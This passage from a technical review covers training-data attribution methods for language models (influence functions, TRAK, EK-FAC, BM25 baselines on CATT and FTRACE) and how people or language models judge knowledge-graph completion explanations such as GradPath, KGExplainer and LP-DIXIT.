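The first remedy is to compute the training documents' gradients from the negative log-odds or, in TRAK, to drop the final factor. The second is to score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all its tokens.

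Suppose three tokens in a 240-token document each score 10 and the rest average zero. The document's average score is 0.125, so it ranks below a 12-token distractor whose tokens each score 0.5. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raises the document's score to at least 3 and leaves the distractor's at 0.5.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with the gradient dot product on one model, trained on 50 facts with 50 documents each and an equal number of distractors.

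| Tokens in the score | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across all the settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, 72 for the gradient dot product, and between 35 and 72 for four other methods.

The remedies address different problems. Without distractors, changing the loss alone raised the gradient dot product from 0.11 to 1.00 at the same number of facts and documents. With distractors, much of the remaining difficulty came from averaging, which favors short texts. Summing the log-odds scores of all the tokens instead of averaging them gave a mean recall of 0.85 for the gradient dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC. Neither change made the usual version of TRAK work on Function Bindings. This version of TRAK has no token scores to select from, and dropping its final factor left recall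 at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact.

A method could also get a perfect score on Function Bindings by only counting answer tokens. Each function has its own answer token, which the genuine documents repeat several times and the distractors contain only once. The improved methods may partly be counting these tokens, because under the negative log-odds, answer tokens were 3 to 11 times as common among the ten highest-scoring positions as in the documents overall.

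Rule Routings is a harder test because all the rules share the same two answers, Cedar and Birch. The remedies helped there too, raising average recall from 0.19 to 0.55 for EK-FAC and from 0.04 to 0.31 for the gradient dot product. Still, no gradient method came close to finding all the documents.

The formula for influence functions also assumes the loss that training minimized, which here was cross-entropy. With the log-odds in the document gradients instead, the score no longer estimates the effect of deleting a document in the original sense. Testing whether the change finds more influential documents therefore requires removing documents and retraining the model.

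### Removal and retraining on FTRACE

Yu and colleagues ran this test on FTRACE, the fact-tracing benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences, using an mT5 model with 300 million parameters. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning, deleted the same number of training examples for every method, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after 11,522 deletions.

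| Method | Original score | Negative log-odds | Negative log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Changing the loss clearly helped all three methods, while selecting the top ten tokens made little difference. Deleting BM25's choices lowered accuracy by 15 points, and deleting every annotated source lowered it by 9. These results support log-odds more strongly than the CATT results do, because they measure the effect on the model directly and come from real sentences.

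Yu and colleagues also retrained the models without deleting anything, a control missing from the earlier experiment by Park and colleagues. These retrained models answered only 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, and Yu and colleagues measured every drop from that level. Park and colleagues had measured from 100%, so retraining alone could account for the small falls they reported for BM25 and the annotated sources.

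Part of the improvement comes from examples that teach a general pattern. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC selected with the log-odds also lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts with the same relations, such as other people's native languages. For TRAK, the drop was 12 points. Accuracy on facts with other relations was almost unchanged. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much as on other facts with the same relations, so the methods also found examples specific to the chosen facts.

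The lists are also very long, at about 230 examples per fact. Deleting 2,000 examples, or 40 per fact, lowered accuracy by only 13 points with the log-odds version of TRAK and 20 points with the best version of EK-FAC.

### How far the CATT results extend

Every answer in CATT is a single token, but a language model's answer may run to several sentences, with different sources for different parts. The benchmark also covers only fine-tuning on one task at a time, and that fine-tuning was unusually destructive. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the original model scored 49.5%, and the three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 20% and 34%. Attribution may work differently in a model that learns new facts without losing so much of its earlier knowledge. In practice, users would also have to choose how many tokens to count without known answers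 to guide them.

BM25 found at least 89% of the right documents in every setting with 50 facts, and usually all of them. The questions share function names or property words with the documents that answer them, so matching words is enough to find them. Yu and colleagues call for datasets without this shortcut. In such a dataset, a document might teach the model something about f7 without naming it, and a method would have to use the model to find the connection.

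## Whether the explanations help people

An attribution method can find the right training examples and still produce a list that people cannot use. Researchers usually test whether explanations are useful in one of four ways. They ask participants which of several explanations they prefer, or how well they understand a given one. Or they ask participants to predict the model's hidden answer, a test known as simulatability, or to find errors in the model's predictions or training data.

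None of these evaluations measures faithfulness. Suppose a graph model predicts that France is in Europe, and the explanation consists of (France, neighbor of, Germany) and (Germany, located in, Europe). Participants would probably like this explanation, understand it, guess "Europe" and judge the prediction correct. They would do the same if a researcher had picked the two triples by hand. Their responses depend on the explanation and on what they already know, so two models that reached the same answer for different reasons would get the same results if participants saw the same explanation. Finding errors in the training data has a similar problem, because an explanation can include mislabeled examples that had no effect on the prediction.

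### What people wanted from graph explanations

Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, began by interviewing five people. Three had a background in machine learning but did not know this task. They saw predictions about family relationships, explained by gradient rollback, and had to judge whether each prediction was true and say what would make an explanation helpful. The other two were engineers who worked on a company's recommender system and answered the same questions about that system's data. The engineers knew the system's users well, but the interviews did not include any users.

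One prediction was that Angela is Marco's sister, and one of the five most influential triples was that Charlotte is Colin's sister. The interviewees considered such disconnected triples nonsensical. They looked for a path linking the two people in the prediction. Lists of more than ten triples confused them, and they preferred two or three.

The triple about Charlotte may still be a faithful explanation. The family dataset has only 112 triples and 12 relations, so a model learns the vector for a relation such as "is sister of" from about nine triples on average. Each could affect predictions about people in a different family.

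### How GradPath chooses a path

Di Mauro and colleagues then built GradPath, which explains a prediction only by paths between its two entities. For Angela and Marco, it returned the triples that make Angela the daughter of Pierre and Marco the son of Pierre. It takes three steps:

1. Search the training graph for paths that connect the subject and object of the prediction, ignoring the direction of the triples.
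2. For each path, use the records from gradient rollback to estimate the model's probabilities as if the path had been missing from training.
3. Score the path by how much each of its triples raises the probability of the next one, and how much the whole path raises the probability of the prediction.

For a path of two triples, $t_1$ and $t_2$, the score for a prediction $t^*$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\,p(t_2\mid G'\cup\{t_1\})-p(t_2\mid G')\;+\;p(t^*\mid G)-p(t^*\mid G')\Bigr]$$

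where $G$ is the training graph and $G'$ is the graph without the path. Only the last two terms concern the prediction. Suppose that in one path the first triple raises the probability of the second by 0.5, while the path raises the probability of the prediction by 0.02. The path scores 0.26. Another path, with increases of 0.1 and 0.3, scores 0.20 and ranks lower, although its estimated effect on the prediction is 15 times as large. The formula therefore favors paths that hang together, which suits human readers better than it suits faithfulness.

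Requiring a path also excludes every influential triple that does not lie on one, such as the triple about Charlotte. Di Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that GradPath may be less faithful than gradient rollback. They note that errors can accumulate along a path and that the error theorem for gradient rollback does not automatically apply to GradPath. They did not delete the paths and retrain the model, so the size of any loss of faithfulness is unknown.

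### Judging predictions with GradPath

Di Mauro and colleagues compared GradPath with gradient rollback by asking people whether predictions were correct. They rejected simulatability, which is how well people can guess a system's output, as artificial. They argue that a doctor using a diagnostic system wants to know whether its diagnosis is right and has no reason to guess what it will be.

Half of the predictions were correct. On the family data, 23 coworkers with a background in machine learning and 105 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the predictions. Another 105 recruits judged predictions from CoDEx, a graph of general facts drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia. After screening out inattentive participants, the researchers kept 26 recruits for the family data and 55 for CoDEx.

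| Measure | Gradient rollback | GradPath |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, coworkers, family data | 35% | 83% |
| Helpful explanations per prediction, coworkers, family data | 0.55 | 1.64 |
| Correct judgments, recruits, CoDEx | 44.7% | 58.0% |
| Average error, recruits, family data | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Average error, recruits, CoDEx | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The average error takes into account how firmly the recruits answered, and ranges from 0 (always firmly right) to 2 (always firmly wrong). Answering "I can't assess the prediction" every time would give an error of 1, so gradient rollback's explanations were almost useless for judging CoDEx predictions.

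With gradient rollback, the coworkers judged only 35% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because "not sure" counted as wrong. "Not sure" is a reasonable answer when the question is about Angela and the explanation is about Charlotte. The gap between 35% and 83% therefore reflects both better judgments and fewer "not sure" answers.

GradPath clearly helped the coworkers, since accepting every prediction would also have given them 50%. But it may have helped because the path itself contains the evidence. A reader told that Angela and Marco are both children of Pierre can work out that they are siblings, regardless of how the model made its prediction. The comparison did not include a baseline that returned the shortest path between the two people without using the model, which might have helped just as much.

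### Choosing the best explanation of a family link

In *Towards Synergistic Path-Based Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people which explanations they preferred. Their method, KGExplainer, combines several paths into one explanation. It removes nearby entities one at a time, relearns the vectors in that part of the graph, and keeps the entities whose removal changes the prediction's score most.

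The researchers picked 20 predicted family links at random and explained each with four methods (KGExplainer, Kelpie, and the path-based methods DRUM and PaGE-Link). The participants were graduate students, PhD students and professors, only some of whom knew about knowledge graphs. For each link, they saw all four explanations as diagrams, without the methods' names, and chose the one that best explained why the model predicted the relationship. At least three people answered each question. KGExplainer was chosen in 65 of the 78 answers (83.3%), compared with about 25% expected by chance.

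The "human evaluation accuracy of 83.3%" in the paper's abstract is a share of votes, and no answer was right or wrong. Participants were asked about the model but saw only the link and the four diagrams, so they could judge whether the facts supported the relationship but could not tell which facts the model had used.

Ma and colleagues also ran an automated test on the same family graph, using a graph neural network trained to imitate the original model. They gave the network only the explanation and checked how many of the predictions originally ranked first stayed first. For KGExplainer, 33% to 35% did, depending on the model explained, compared with 28% for Kelpie, 27% for PaGE-Link, 16% for DRUM and 27% for randomly chosen connecting paths. KGExplainer's lead was far smaller in this test than in the vote, and random paths did about as well as Kelpie and PaGE-Link, which were both in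 the vote. It would be useful to know how many votes random paths would have won.

### A language model in place of the reader

Experts who can judge predictions about drugs or proteins are hard to recruit. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, use a language model in their place. It answers a query such as (France, located in, ?) twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If $S$ is the language model's answer and $o$ is the graph model's prediction, an explanation $x$ of the query $q$ scores

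$$F(q,x)=\mathbb{1}[S(q,x)=o]-\mathbb{1}[S(q,\emptyset)=o]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 if the explanation leads the language model to the prediction, −1 if it leads it away, and 0 if it makes no difference.

The substitution assumes that the language model, without an explanation, would answer about as well as the intended reader. A language model can already answer that France is in Europe, so every explanation of that prediction would score 0 unless it was misleading. The same explanation might help a reader who did not know this.

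The test also assumes that the language model uses the explanation as a person would. But many explanations contain the answer. CRIAGE, for example, always returns a triple with the same object as the prediction, so its explanation of the French example would mention Europe, and the language model could score 1 by copying that name. *GRainsaCK* (2025), which presents the same three researchers' software for the test, describes baselines that could expose such copying. One baseline selects random triples that contain the predicted object.

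The prompt given to the language model also assumes that the graph model's answer is correct. Simulatability concerns what the graph model will answer, but the prompt asks for the answer that makes the triple true. If the graph model wrongly placed France in Asia, an explanation that led the language model to give the same answer would score 1 and count as beneficial. This mismatch matters less when researchers test only correct predictions.

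Barile and colleagues report "an overall agreement" between their scores and user evaluations. The user ratings come from a graph of French royal families, for which people rated how intuitive each explanation was. The software sorts these ratings into three groups and treats the lowest as equivalent to a score of −1, although an explanation rated less intuitive than others has not necessarily misled anyone.

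In one comparison of explanation methods, single facts were the most effective. The people Di Mauro and colleagues interviewed preferred two or three connected triples. KGExplainer's explanations on the family graph averaged between 3 and 15 triples, depending on its settings. The best length may depend on the task, or a language model may need fewer triples than a person.

Researchers have also used a language model in place of people to judge explanations that highlight words. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank the words in a text by how much they supported a classifier's label. On about 80 examples from each of two datasets, the correlation between its rankings and a single researcher's was 0.71 to 0.86. Lu and Ma then used GPT-4's rankings as the standard for plausibility.

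GPT-4's rankings also did better on faithfulness tests than several methods that examine the classifier's gradients or attention. Lu and Ma conclude that explanations can be both faithful and plausible. That conclusion is reasonable for short texts in which one or two words determine the label, since a good classifier and a sensible reader will pick the same words. It gives little guidance for cases where the model relies on something a reader would not expect.

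### Questions that users ask

Lonardi and colleagues approach usefulness from the user's question. Explanation methods address which training triples affect a prediction's score, and by how much. Users have questions about a particular subject, and the paper gives three examples, each of which matches a different kind of explanation:

- Would the model rank the reaction "A produces B" lower if it had not seen that A reacts with C? A necessary explanation answers this directly.
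- If the model learned only that protein A interacts with protein B, would it still rank "A activates C" first? This calls for a sufficient explanation. Kelpie's version is a doubtful answer, because it relies on the rest of the graph.
- Would a newly discovered interaction between drugs A and B raise the score of "A treats C"? Here the explanation is a plausible triple that the graph does not yet contain.

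Even a correct answer to the last question is only about the model. Lonardi and colleagues warn that explanations do not reveal causal relationships in the world. Adding the interaction may raise the treatment's score, but only laboratory experiments can establish whether the drug works better.

Their three examples are still closer to a developer's questions than to a biologist's, since they are all about ranks, scores or training data. A biologist would more likely ask whether A really activates C, and would need evidence about the proteins. The paper's appendix partly acknowledges this, suggesting that a data scientist might prefer a graph and a doctor a sentence, which a language model could write. But that sentence might mention an enzyme or a metabolic pathway that appears in none of the influential triples, which would make the explanation more convincing but less faithful.

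Lonardi and colleagues call for more evaluation with people, so that researchers do not claim a method explains predictions when nobody can interpret its output. Such studies can show whether an explanation answers a user's question, but checking that the answer is true of the model still requires removing triples and retraining.

### Debugging with unintuitive explanations

Someone debugging a model may learn most from an explanation that seems wrong. When a model inferred an active sentence from a passive one, Han and colleagues were shown odd sentence pairs that did not justify the inference but made them suspect a word-overlap shortcut. A method designed for plausibility might have returned a pair that made the same switch from passive to active, which would have hidden the problem.

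Di Mauro and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a fully faithful explanation, such as a neural network's complete weights, is impossible to understand. That is true of a complete account of the model, but a list of three triples can be accurate about their influence without describing the rest of the model. A developer also has time to investigate an odd triple, unlike a doctor with a patient waiting.

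Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues tested their artifact-detection methods for text in a small user study with language researchers and described the results as promising. A stricter test of whether explanations help people find more errors would give some participants the most influential training texts, others random texts with the same label, and others the texts that BM25 selects. The participants would correct the errors they found, and the experimenters would then retrain the model to see whose corrections fixed the prediction.
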